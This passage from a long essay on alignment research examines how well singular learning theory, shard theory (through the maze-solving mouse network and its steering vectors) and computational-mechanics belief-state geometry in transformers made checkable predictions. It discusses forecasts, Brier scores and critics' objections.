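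This is a derived numerical prediction that could easily have been wrong, although the main text doesn't say whether the researchers calculated it before they ran the sampling. It supports the trade-off between loss and complexity, and it shows that a formula for infinitely many samples can work with a few hundred. It is weaker evidence for the more advanced parts of the theory, because λ for these polygons is half the number of directions in which the parameters aren't free. A statistician could have got the same coefficients without singular learning theory by discarding the free directions.

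The results for SGD were mixed. Chen and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 samples, starting close to a four-cornered solution to make transitions easier to see. They also started 400 runs from samples of an early posterior. In both experiments the loss stayed level for a while near one of the known solutions, then dropped as the estimated coefficient rose, which is the pattern the theory implies. But the switch from pentagon to hexagon, whose timing they had calculated, never appeared under SGD.

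They responded with a weaker conjecture, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that every transition SGD makes corresponds to one that the posterior makes. The hypothesis allows the posterior to make transitions that SGD doesn't, so the missing switch doesn't count against it. It could still fail if SGD moved to a solution with a lower loss and a lower coefficient. They devised the hypothesis to fit these results, and their analysis couldn't establish whether two of the transitions they observed had Bayesian counterparts.

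### Stages of training in a small language model

Calculating a coefficient exactly used to require difficult algebraic geometry and a PhD student's work for each model. Murfet was very pessimistic about doing it for large networks. His colleague Susan Wei and his student Edmund Lau tried stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, an approximate sampling method that takes little compute. It starts from a trained network and repeatedly nudges the parameters, partly toward lower loss and partly at random, while a penalty holds them near their starting point. The researchers record how far the loss rises on average, which is less when the solution has more freedom.

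To check the estimates, they needed networks with known coefficients. Miki Aoyagi had derived exact values for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another. The estimates were fairly accurate for such networks with up to 100 million parameters, which surprised Murfet. He says they have "basically no idea" whether the values are right for language models, and he trusts changes in the estimate more than its absolute size.

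On AXRP, he also describes a 2024 study of how a transformer with about three million parameters develops *in-context learning*, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The researchers found four or five stages of training, barely visible in the loss curve, in which the model learned different kinds of things. Preliminary results for a version of GPT-2 about fifty times larger looked similar.

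Murfet says that a year earlier his group had doubted whether the phase transitions would appear even in toy systems. They had a reason to look for stages, but the theory did not imply how many there would be, when they would start, or what the model would learn in each. The researchers interpreted the stages after finding them. Other researchers had been discussing development in stages without using the theory, so finding stages in a language model is only weak evidence for the theory over its rivals.

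The smooth loss curves of large models look like evidence against sudden transitions. Murfet's explanation is that a large model learns many things at once. Its steady progress in memorising the names of US presidents, for example, could hide the sudden formation of an unrelated structure. This is plausible, but on its own it would make almost any loss curve compatible with the theory. Researchers could test it by freezing all but one part of the model and measuring the learning coefficient of that part alone.

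In AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland describes doing this in a two-layer transformer. Its *attention heads* are the parts that carry information from one word to another. The coefficients of heads with different jobs changed in different ways, so the researchers could group the heads automatically by those changes. One job is induction, which means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. When the researchers measured the coefficients on computer code, those of the induction heads rose, and one head's coefficient diverged from the others. Further analysis showed that this head specialised in punctuation and other syntax.

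They also noticed that one version of the coefficient began to fall in the first layer while still rising in the second, which suggested that information about common word sequences was moving from one layer to the other. They confirmed this in a handful of cases. By switching off heads and the connections between them, they also found a circuit nobody had predicted, in which heads in the two layers together match nested brackets and quotation marks. Here the coefficient worked more like the instruments Wentworth recommends, because it revealed something odd that the researchers could investigate with other methods.

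### Changing the data slightly

A *susceptibility* measures how much some property of a network would change if its training data changed slightly, for example if the data contained a little more code. Researchers can estimate it without retraining the network. They nudge the parameters at random, as they do to estimate λ, and check whether the nudges that raise the overall loss also tend to raise the loss on a particular word. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed these values for individual words and word fragments in context.

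Researchers can nudge one head at a time to build a table with a row for each word and a column for each head, then look for the main patterns in the table. According to Hoogland, the first pattern in a small transformer was roughly uniform and not very interesting. The second separated the induction heads from all the others, and the words most closely associated with it continued a pattern from earlier in the text. Researchers already knew about induction heads from other methods, so this was a check that the new method can recover a known structure.

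In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), researchers computed 780,000 sets of susceptibilities for Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, and plotted them so that similar ones lay close together. They found clusters that, after seeing them, they described as corresponding to the starts of sentences, mathematics, code and hundreds of other patterns. They also report that the structure persists in larger models.

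*Bayesian influence functions*, a related method, give predictions that are easier to prove wrong. They estimate how a model's performance on one example would change if another example had more weight in training. Each estimate is a numerical prediction made in advance, which researchers can check by retraining the model on modified data. In his 2025 talk, Hoogland said that forthcoming papers would show what his team thought were the best results yet on this test. Timaeus hopes eventually to work in the other direction, and *Patterning* (2026) uses susceptibilities and λ to work out which changes to the data would produce a desired structure.

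### A test with a billion parameters

Most of these studies interpret a network using the same measurements they are trying to validate. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, avoided this by first identifying a mechanism without the theory. They studied how Pythia-1B learns to close brackets, using 154 copies of the model saved at different points in training. They switched off or altered parts of the network to see which ones mattered, and assigned roles to 26 of its 144 components. They then compared the effects of these changes with the shape of the loss landscape around each component.

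They derived four predictions. The simplest was that when a component becomes more important to the model's output, the loss should become more sensitive to its parameters. Across training, the median correlation between the two changes was 0.51. It was almost the same, 0.50, when each component's sensitivity was compared with the importance of a typical component instead of its own, so most of the agreement came from a trend that the whole model shared. In the final model, estimates of λ ranked the components much as switching them off did, with a correlation of 0.64, but this fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text.

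Eight heads in the first layer can compensate for one another, so switching off one has little effect but switching off all eight has a large one. Ji and colleagues' second prediction was that measurements of single heads would track the small individual effects but not the joint effect, and they found correlations of 0.71 and 0.03, respectively. A third prediction, about interactions between pairs of components, held weakly, with correlations of about 0.15 for pairs in the circuit and 0.05 for other pairs.

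The paper derives these predictions from its mathematics and then tests them, though its main text doesn't say that the predictions came before the data. The first is also hard to credit to singular learning theory, because anyone would expect the loss to be more sensitive to the parameters of an important component. The remaining prediction was about the part of an estimate that doesn't come from the ordinary curvature of the loss. Close to the trained parameters this part was very small, typically 0.03% of the estimate at one of the settings tested.

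Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the standard sampling method. In Pythia-1B, it moved the parameters by several times their typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. A penalty strong enough to prevent this made the result depend only on the penalty. Other researchers have applied the theory's methods to models with 6.9 and 9 billion parameters, but they had no independently identified mechanism to compare their results with. Their measurements may still be useful, but it isn't clear that they describe the immediate neighbourhood of the trained network, as λ does.

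### Carroll, Hoogland and the question of what the theory predicts

Liam Carroll wrote a master's thesis on phase transitions in neural networks at the University of Melbourne in 2021. He then based a series of forum posts on it, which introduced the theory to alignment researchers. One reader asked whether such a complicated theory made any concrete predictions about the design or performance of networks, for instance about which activation functions (the rules neurons apply to their inputs, such as ReLU) would work well.

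Carroll answered that it couldn't yet. He said it could predict why certain phase transitions happen, and promised to show this for small two-layer ReLU networks in a later post. He hoped others could generalise this to deeper networks. The reader also objected that nobody had shown SGD finds solutions with low coefficients, and Carroll agreed that this was an open question.

Mentors should be happy with an answer like this from a mentee. Carroll named a system simple enough for the theory to have consequences, and he identified the assumption that would have to hold for larger systems. Two years after his thesis, Chen and colleagues ran a similar experimental test, and they thank him for his feedback.

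Jesse Hoogland, a former MATS scholar who is now executive director of Timaeus, also wrote an early introduction to the theory. On AXRP, he explains that Murfet and his students focus on the fundamental theory, while Timaeus trains models, measures their coefficients and tries to apply the tools to the largest models as quickly as possible. Much of the work is finding out how far predictions about Bayesian learners carry over to SGD. The two closely linked groups thus divide theory and experiment between them, whereas Wentworth paired individuals.

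The two introductions had bold titles. Carroll called one of his posts *Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, and Hoogland wrote in the title that networks generalise because of "one weird trick". In the post, Hoogland also linked complex singularities to simpler functions, and simpler functions to better generalisation. Joar Skalse, another alignment researcher, thought the theory did not show this.

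### Skalse's objection

Skalse begins *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* with a puzzle. A network with 500,000 parameters can learn to recognise digits from 50,000 images and then do well on new ones. The same kind of network can often fit images with random labels, so its success can't be due to an inability to express bad solutions. It must somehow tend to find good ones. His argument that singular learning theory doesn't explain this tendency goes as follows:

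1. To explain how a learner generalises, we have to know which functions it tends to choose among those that fit the data.
2. For a Bayesian learner, this depends on the initial probabilities of the parameter settings and on which function each setting produces.
3. Singular learning theory makes hardly any assumptions about either.
4. So it can't explain why neural networks generalise well.

The theory does imply that a Bayesian learner will tend towards solutions with low coefficients. But Skalse denies that a low coefficient has to mean a simple function. His example is a learner with 15 parameters that fits the curve

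θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

He says that, given a single data point, this learner will favour a complicated curve such as x⁴ over a simpler one, because more changes to the parameters leave the complicated curve unchanged.

Murfet wasn't sure that the example worked, and it doesn't. Each of the five terms has to match one target value, and each adds 1/2 to λ whatever the target is, so λ is 5/2 for every curve. But the example is easy to repair with a learner that has one parameter, b, and fits the line (1 − b³)x. Near the flat line, where b is 1, the loss rises as the square of the change in b, so λ is 1/2. Near the sloping line y = x, where b is 0, the loss rises only as b⁶, so λ is 1/6. The sloping line therefore counts as simpler. Murfet had already granted that some example of this kind must exist.

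His reply separates two versions of the puzzle. One is how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all. The older theory, for models in which every parameter matters, uses half the number of parameters in place of λ. For Skalse's digit network, that gives an extra loss of 250,000/50,000, or 5, even though guessing at random among ten digits gives a loss of only 2.3. If λ were 2,500, the extra loss would be 0.05. Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to solving this version, apart from questions such as whether real datasets are large enough and how SGD relates to the posterior.

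The other version of the question is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people actually use. Murfet conceded that the theory "doesn't supply any deep reason" for this, but maintained that it reduces the problem to the narrower question of why networks trained on natural data reach solutions with low loss, low λ and a low value of one other quantity. Skalse accepted that the reduction was relevant, but said that Murfet had stated Skalse's criticism better than Skalse had.

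Murfet also conceded that people had come away from workshops and forum posts believing the theory had solved more than it had, and that the criticism of how its supporters presented it was fair. Carroll defended his title as a way to draw attention to a theory almost nobody had heard of. He thought Skalse's polynomial was a pathological case and expected λ to track simplicity reasonably well in real networks. Skalse agreed about real networks but pointed out that this is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the theorems.

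Skalse argues for a rival explanation, in which simple functions correspond to exponentially more parameter settings than complex ones, and training with SGD resembles picking at random among the settings that fit the data. He therefore doesn't object to treating SGD as roughly Bayesian. He and Murfet eventually agreed that singular learning theory is most promising for explaining phase transitions. Nobody ran an experiment to settle any of this, but as with Soares's questions about windows, a small example was enough to show which claim the theorems didn't support.

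Hoogland is more careful in his 2025 talk than in his early post, but he still has the same ambition. He presents freedom in the parameters as the answer to why networks generalise better than people expected, then says that the theory "solves" (his quotation marks) generalisation only for Bayesian learners and for new data like the training data.

### Vaintrob's objection

Dmitry Vaintrob has measured the learning coefficient in his own experiments. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he argues that the theory's predictions sometimes fail "to first order", meaning that even the rough size of the answer is wrong. His argument is about Bayesian learning itself, so the gap between SGD and the posterior can't explain the failures.

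He accepts that the theorems hold for a network of fixed size as the number of samples goes to infinity. But real networks have so many parameters that reaching this limit might take exponentially many samples. The theorems also require the freedom in the parameters to be exact, and even a slight imperfection removes it.

For example, a loss of w⁴ has a coefficient of 1/4. If a small imperfection changes the loss to w⁴ + 0.0001w², the theoretical coefficient becomes 1/2, because the squared term dominates when w is tiny. But the two terms are equal when each is 0.00000001, so a learner would need around 100 million samples to notice the difference. With fewer samples, 1/4 is more useful. An approximate version of the theory can therefore work, and Vaintrob asks when it does.

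One of his examples is a network that learns modular addition. A rival approach, *mean-field theory*, treats the network as a large collection of neurons and calculates how a typical one behaves. It predicts that each neuron's incoming parameters will look like a random draw from one fixed distribution. According to Vaintrob, experiments confirmed this in networks trained with a method that approximates Bayesian learning. The free energy then grows with the number of neurons, by an amount that depends on the whole distribution. In singular learning theory, the free energy should instead depend on the neighbourhood of one especially degenerate solution, with a coefficient that is a fraction such as 17/2, which the mean-field number generally isn't.

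His other example is a linear network that learns to reproduce a large matrix as the product of two smaller ones. If some of the large matrix's singular values (its strengths in different directions) are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero, singular learning theory gives the right answer. In the weight matrices of real networks, the singular values decrease gradually, with the i-th value roughly proportional to i^(−0.4). The hundredth is then about 16% of the first and almost the same size as the hundred-and-first, so a theorist has no natural cutoff below which to treat values as zero. Vaintrob reports that the resulting prediction gets both the size of the free energy and its growth with the number of samples wrong, though he leaves out much of the mathematics.

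He is nevertheless enthusiastic about Timaeus's experiments. He thinks susceptibilities and estimates of λ are sound measurements borrowed from statistical physics, and that they would be meaningful whether or not the network was near a singularity. If he is right, their success supports a broader approach that mean-field theory also uses, but adds little support for singular learning theory in particular.

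Murfet partly answered this earlier on AXRP, where he said that the terms missing from the formula could prevent phase transitions even in toy systems, and that whether the theory applies to very large models is an empirical question. Researchers can also estimate λ accurately in a deep linear network with 100 million parameters, but those estimates test the sampling method in a case where the mathematics is known. Vaintrob's matrix example is also a linear network, so the theory could work well for some linear networks and badly for others, depending on whether their singular values have a gap.

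The two sides of this disagreement make different predictions about the estimate of λ, which depends on a setting that acts like the number of samples. If a network is near a singularity of the kind the theory describes, the estimate should level off at λ as researchers increase this setting. Vaintrob expects that it won't in realistic networks. Ji and colleagues calculated the part of the estimate that comes from curvature in Pythia-1B and found that it grew by a factor of about 16 when they increased the setting a hundredfold. It kept growing because there was no gap between the large and small curvatures. This agrees with Vaintrob, at least over the range they studied. A mentee could write down both predictions and then repeat the measurement on a small modular addition network, where mean-field theory also gives a number.

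## The maze network: a mentored team writes down its forecasts before looking

In early 2023, Alex Turner and his MATS mentees, Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer, each recorded predictions while they studied a network that somebody else had trained. They wanted to know how well shard theory, which Turner had developed with Quintin Pope, described the network.

According to shard theory, training usually gives an agent several separate influences on its actions, called shards, rather than a single objective. Each shard becomes active in situations like the ones that led to rewards in the past. A person with a biscuit shard might take a biscuit whenever the tin is in sight but never cross town to buy more. Filan (2023), introducing an AXRP interview with Pope, asks whether superhuman AI will look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or a "mishmash of contextually activated desires"; shard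 theorists lean towards the latter.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner's earlier theorems about power-seeking show that in many environments, most ways of assigning rewards make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open. Suppose one corridor leads to a single room and another leads to three, and someone assigns rewards to the four rooms at random. The best room will be down the second corridor 75% of the time, so an optimal agent will usually go that way.

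A trained network need not be optimal, so the theorems don't determine which corridor it would take. Turner came to reject a common assumption used to fill this gap, that a network trained with a reward will represent that reward internally and try to maximise it. He thinks of reward as something that changes the network's parameters during training. In a comment on the maze results, he wrote that treating training as a search for reward-maximising behaviour "mispredicts what happens".

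He had also stopped writing about shard theory. He explained on *ricraz's shortform*, Richard Ngo's page of short posts, that he was tired of arguing about it and hadn't confirmed even his basic suspicion that real systems develop several situational shards. He decided to "just get results empirically".

### Forecasts about a mouse

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to steer a mouse through random mazes to a piece of cheese. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The mouse starts at the bottom left. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five squares at the top right, and the mouse learned to reach it reliably. The team then studied what the mouse did when the cheese was elsewhere.

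Each member wrote down probabilities for the results. They hoped this would reduce hindsight bias and help them notice what they could foresee and what surprised them. Before publishing anything, Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, invited other people to do the same in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023). He promised to share the results whether or not they confirmed his hunches. The table gives four of the questions, with answers from people who commented.

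| Question | Commenters' credences | What the team reported |
|---|---|---|
| Will the team conclude that the network combines at least two sub-policies, one for cheese and one for the top-right corner? | 60–85% | Roughly, but its goals are richer than these two |
| Does it have several contextually activated goals, and not a single objective or something weirder? | 15–60% | Yes |
| In at least 75% of mazes, can someone easily send the mouse to a range of places by editing at most 0.1% of the activations? | 10–62% | Often for some places, seldom for others |
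| Is the mouse more likely to take cheese that is closer in a straight line, other things being equal? | 70% (one person) | Yes, though the evidence varied |

The first question is about what the team would conclude, so the team judged its own forecast. One commenter declined to give a number and wrote "conclude what you want".

Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues (2023) published the main results in March in a forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. When asked about particular questions, Turner replied that the team didn't have answers to all of them, and that he had included some to keep readers from guessing what the team had found. He had promised a retrospective with the team's own answers. The results post repeats that promise and gives three of Turner's credences about steering, but none of Mini's or Grietzer's, so readers can't use it to score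 the mentees' forecasts.

Recording forecasts didn't stop the team from seeing what it expected. In some mazes the mouse goes neither to the cheese nor to the corner. The team had expected the mouse to have a cheese goal and a corner goal, and admits it dismissed such mazes as exceptions until shortly before publication. Mini's diagrams helped correct mistakes like this by showing which way the mouse would tend to move from every square.

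### Scoring a commenter

In many mazes there is a *decision square*, where the path to the cheese splits off from the path to the top-right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a paper with the same title as the post, the team (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) found that the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 such mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time, with over a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese".

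An appendix to the questionnaire had included questions about how distances like these would affect the mouse's choice. These questions are easier to score because they depend less on what the team means by a goal. The *Brier score* of a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if false. One commenter gave the probabilities below.

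| The mouse takes the cheese more often when ... | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cheese is closer to the decision square in a straight line | 70% | true | 0.09 |
| the cheese is fewer steps from the decision square | 73% | true | 0.07 |
| the cheese is closer to the top-right square in a straight line | 90% | true | 0.01 |
| the decision square is closer to the top-right block in a straight line | 40% | false | 0.16 |

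The average is 0.08. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. This is a good score, but the distances are related to one another, so leaning the right way on four of them is weaker evidence of skill than doing so on four unrelated questions.

The same commenter gave only a 20% chance to several contextually activated goals and 70% to something weirder. They could therefore predict the mouse's behaviour well while thinking shard theory's account of it was probably wrong.

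### What followed from shard theory

The prediction about straight-line distance is the one most likely to have been derived from theory rather than guessed. Because of the walls, cheese two squares away may be twenty steps away on foot. A mouse that only wanted its reward as soon as possible would care only about the number of steps. According to shard theory, cheese that looks close should activate cheese-seeking because it resembles what the network saw just before past rewards. This also requires the added assumption that the network responds to closeness in the picture. Turner had proposed testing for this effect before the project started, and Turner and colleagues report that they predicted it from the theory.

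Of the three effects that held up, this one has the weakest support. When Grietzer redid the statistics in April, the effect disappeared in some analyses of a second set of 10,000 runs, and the team called the evidence for it weak. The October paper reports the effect again, after controlling for the number of steps. It also reports that its behavioural findings mostly held in more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese in regions of different sizes.

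Other people also predicted the effect without using shard theory. One commenter expected straight-line distance, but not walking distance, to matter, reasoning that the easiest thing for a convolutional network to learn would be to approach nearby cheese wherever it was. This commenter had talked to the team and warned that the answers might be slightly spoiled. The commenter with the good score thought the effect was 90% likely under shard theory and 70% likely under rival views. On those estimates, a success should raise someone's confidence in the theory from 20% to only about 24%. A success is much stronger evidence against the view that training produces pure reward-seekers. Turner thought the results refuted "extremely confident versions" of that view, but another commenter doubted that anyone held it.

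The same reasoning led the team to mispredict the effect of the distance from the decision square to the top-right block. The team expected a mouse further from the corner to be less drawn to the cheese, because its situation would look less like training. The first analysis showed the opposite. Grietzer's follow-up attributed this to a statistical artefact, which is plausible because the distances were correlated. In this case the team blamed an auxiliary assumption about its statistics and did not change the theory.

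Much of the questionnaire tested general intuition about networks. One question asked whether a simple linear formula could recover the cheese's position from activations about halfway through the network. Commenters put the probability at 60–80%. They hardly needed a theory of values to make that forecast, since a network trained to find cheese has to locate it. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, had a similar doubt about the theory as a whole. He compared it to a standard design in which one component is a neural network that estimates value, and he suspected that replacing that network with "a bunch of shards" didn't change any predictions.

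Another commenter suggested that the team should have written down what it expected if a particular assumption held and what it expected if the assumption failed. Otherwise, after a wrong prediction, people can keep the assumptions they are most attached to and give up a different one.

### Making the mouse ignore the cheese

The team's first attempt to change the network's behaviour was very simple. They ran it on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without cheese, and subtracted one set of activations from the other at a layer about halfway through. They called the difference, a list of 32,768 numbers, the *cheese vector*:

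cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

When they subtracted this vector every time the network chose a move in that maze, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese and headed towards the top right. Random numbers of similar size made its behaviour incoherent, so the effect didn't come from disturbance alone.

Adding the cheese vector did almost nothing. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the vector controls the strength of a cheese shard, since a stronger shard should have made the mouse more drawn to cheese. Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector stopped the network from detecting cheese in that part of the picture, and that adding it made no difference because the network could already detect the cheese. If so, a vector from one maze should work in another maze with the cheese in the same place, and fail if the cheese is somewhere else. Both predictions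 turned out to be true. Grietzer had derived them from an explanation fitted to a known result, though they were about the network's perception rather than its values.

Turner later made a second vector that drew the mouse to the top-right corner. The team could combine it with the cheese vector to weaken one tendency and strengthen another at the same time. But subtracting the corner vector didn't make the mouse less likely to go to the corner, which surprised the team.

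### Moving the cheese inside the network

The layer the team edited has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. While looking through them, Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was. The team found 11 such channels by eye.

To check whether these channels carried the cheese's position, the team replaced their activations with ones from a different maze. If position was all they carried, the swap should change the mouse's behaviour only when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time when the cheese was elsewhere, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's position, plus something else. An earlier version of the test, which averaged changes in probability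 over whole mazes, gave 1.26% when the cheese was elsewhere and 0.88% when it was in the same place. Turner thought this result was weaker than he would expect if the hypothesis were true.

Turner also had a hunch that moving the positive values in channel 55 would move the mouse. He tried it at once and, "in a fit of passion", forgot to record a prediction. Setting a single activation to +5.5 often sent the mouse towards the matching part of the maze. Nobody on the team had forecast this in writing, though it was probably the project's most striking result.

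Mini and colleagues measured how well the edits worked by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the way to a target. In mazes 13 squares wide, editing one channel gave 0.647 and editing all 11 gave 0.695. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.647 means the mouse has about a 1% chance of reaching the target without a wrong or wasted step. Putting real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team hadn't found.

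One commenter had been 75% confident that the team couldn't easily steer the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes at least a third of the time. When someone asked how often this worked in the largest mazes, Turner guessed 50% for the top left and about 14% for the bottom right. By those estimates, the commenter was wrong about the top left but correct about the bottom right.

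People also disagreed about what the edit had changed. A commenter asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Turner answered that motivation has to be made of simple parts like this, and that changing the mouse's belief about the cheese's location changes what it pursues. The team added that different cheese channels seemed to trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. That would support shard theory's claim that goals are made of separable pieces, but the team said it didn't yet understand how the rest of the network used these channels.

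### Did the theory predict steering?

In a later online argument about AI risk, Turner told a sceptic that he had predicted his steering results in one of their conversations, and that the sceptic had expected the opposite. He called the results a strong prediction of his models, because he had thought of steering vectors by considering how to activate shards more or less strongly. He took them as evidence against the idea that nobody can alter intelligence and goals separately. The sceptic thought their views would probably lead to the same predictions in the short term, and to different ones only for much more advanced AI.

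Turner's claim has some support. He has said that he wouldn't have tried the project or its edits without shard theory, and the edits worked on a network that nobody had trained to tolerate them. But the conversation was private, so other people can't check what either of them forecast. The team's post also credits earlier work on a "truth vector" in language models with inspiring the cheese vector, so shard theory wasn't the only source of the idea. And Turner's reasoning implies that adding a vector should strengthen a shard, but adding the cheese vector didn't. The theory seems to have been a good guide to what to try, even if the successes do little to confirm it.

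His written record on language models is easier to check. Early in the project, he gave a 60% chance that this kind of editing could quickly remove or change a language model's values without further training. On 4 March 2023 he lowered this to 35% because some other vectors had failed in the maze, and on 9 March he raised it to 65% after seeing new results and learning of related work. If we count later successes as making the claim true, his three forecasts have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.42 and 0.12.

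By the end of 2023, several groups had steered language models by adding vectors to their activations. In 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had turned up one of its internal features. Turner then returned to the maze post to "claim the points" for his 60%, and called himself "extremely prescient". He didn't mention the drop to 35%. He also wrote that he had made the forecast well before anyone used steering vectors on language models, but his own team's paper cites 2022 work that had done so. Golden Gate Claude is evidence for the technique but hardly bears on shard theory, because a model can have features that researchers can turn up or down whether or not it has shards.

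*[April Fools’] Definitive confirmation of shard theory*, a joke post from three weeks after the maze results, urges people to test how well they can predict today's alignment results before making claims about superintelligence. One critic of shard theory predicted that as maze-solvers improve, treating them as pure cheese-finders will predict their behaviour better than shard theory does, and that this will happen by the time they reach human-level ability. Another critic proposed training DreamerV3, a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, on the same maze task. The code for both was already available, and shard theorists could write down beforehand how often they expect the DreamerV3 mouse to walk past the cheese.

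## Belief states in transformers: a theory that says what shape to look for

Computational mechanics implies a particular pattern of numbers inside a network, at least for small problems, whereas shard theory only gave Turner's team ideas about what to try on the maze network. Physicists developed computational mechanics to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. It treats a stream of data as the output of a process with hidden states, and describes what an ideal predictor of that stream has to keep track of. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used this framework to calculate a shape and then looked for that shape in trained transformers. Adam Shai came from neuroscience. Paul Riechers, who led the project with him, is a theoretical physicist and was a MATS scholar for part of the work.

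### Updating a belief

Suppose a machine has two hidden states, A and B. It emits the symbol 0 with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.3 in state B, and otherwise emits 1. After each symbol it switches state with probability 0.2. An observer knows all this but sees only the symbols. The observer's *belief state* is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far.

The observer starts at 50-50 and sees a 0. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the machine was in A is

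0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%

The machine may then switch, so the probability that it is in A now is

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%

The new belief is 65-35. If the first symbol had been a 1, the same two steps would have given 27.5% for A.

However long the observer watches, a 0 leaves the belief in A between about 48% and 74%, and a 1 leaves it between about 22% and 37%, so it never lands between 37% and 48%. Each range also has a gap inside it. After a 0, the belief is between 48% and 58% if the symbol before was a 1, and between 64% and 74% if it was another 0. Longer histories keep splitting the ranges, because each symbol squeezes all the possible beliefs into a smaller range. The reachable beliefs therefore form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

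With three hidden states, a belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. Each symbol squeezes the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy, which contains still smaller copies.

### From beliefs to activations

A network that learns only to predict the next symbol still needs a full belief state, and one of Shai and colleagues' examples shows why. A process endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Someone who starts watching at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random bit comes next. Someone who sees "10" can't tell which of the two symbols was the random one. For both observers, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the symbol after that is certain to be 0 for the first observer, and is 0 only a quarter of the time for the second. A predictor that treated the two histories alike would do worse one step later.

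A theorem in computational mechanics covers recurrent networks, which carry a memory from each step to the next. To predict as well as possible, such a network must keep in memory everything from the past that helps predict the whole future. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to transformers, because they can look back at earlier symbols, so the 2024 paper extends it to them as a hypothesis. The team also assumed that a transformer would store its beliefs linearly, so that weighted sums of its activations would give the probabilities. The theory doesn't require this, and someone later built a transformer by hand that solves one of the team's test problems perfectly without storing its beliefs linearly.

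With these auxiliary assumptions, the theory implies that if we run a well-trained transformer on every possible input and apply a single linear map to its activations, the resulting points should form the fractal. Different beliefs should map to different points even when they give the same probabilities for the next symbol.

### Finding the fractal

The main test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. The state stays the same 90% of the time, and each symbol matches the current state 85% of the time. The team trained a four-layer transformer, with 64 activations at each position, for a million steps on sequences of ten symbols. They then used linear regression to find the weighted sums of the last layer's activations that best matched the true beliefs.

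The points formed the predicted fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, so a typical error was roughly two percentage points. The regression had 195 adjustable numbers, far too few to produce this fractal from nearly 89,000 possible inputs unless the information was already in the network's activations. When the team fitted the regression to a random 20% of the inputs, it worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal was blurrier in copies of the network saved earlier in training.

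Nobody could have adjusted the target to suit the network, because anyone can calculate it from the process alone, and Sarah Marzen, a team member, had studied Mess3 with the physicist James Crutchfield years before. Shai explained that the team chose Mess3 because its fractal made "a good falsifiable test", in reply to a comment titled *Is it accurate to summarize the headline result as follows?*

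The famous Mess3 picture, however, can't show whether the network stores beliefs or only its prediction of the next symbol. In Mess3, each belief gives different probabilities for the next symbol, and a linear map converts beliefs into those probabilities and back.

A less famous test, which uses the RRXOR process, can show whether a network represents beliefs or only next-bit probabilities. The process generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about it, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. The distances between beliefs recovered from the network closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect) but only poorly matched the distances between the next-bit probabilities (0.31).

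The team didn't find this shape in any single layer, including the last. It appeared only when they fitted the regression to all the layers together. The theory explains why the last layer lacks the shape, since that layer only has to produce the next bit. But the theory hadn't implied that the beliefs would be spread over several layers, so that part of the explanation was added afterward to fit the result.

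### A different fractal halfway through

Riechers and Shai went on to mentor their own stream at MATS. They meet scholars in person early on to teach them the theory, then meet weekly while the scholars lead their own projects. One such project produced *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025), which reports a departure from the ideal and uses it to extend the theory. Mateusz Piotrowski ran most of the experiments with Shai as his mentor, and Riechers developed the mathematics with both of them.

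They trained single-layer transformers on versions of Mess3. In such a layer, attention heads first gather information from earlier positions, then a second stage processes each position separately. The activations formed the expected fractal after both stages, but a different one between them. The original theory couldn't explain the second fractal because it describes what an ideal predictor knows, but not how a transformer might calculate it.

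An ideal observer works in sequence, calculating each belief from the one before. Attention handles all the earlier symbols at once and adds up their contributions. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore asked what belief a predictor would reach if every symbol had to contribute independently:

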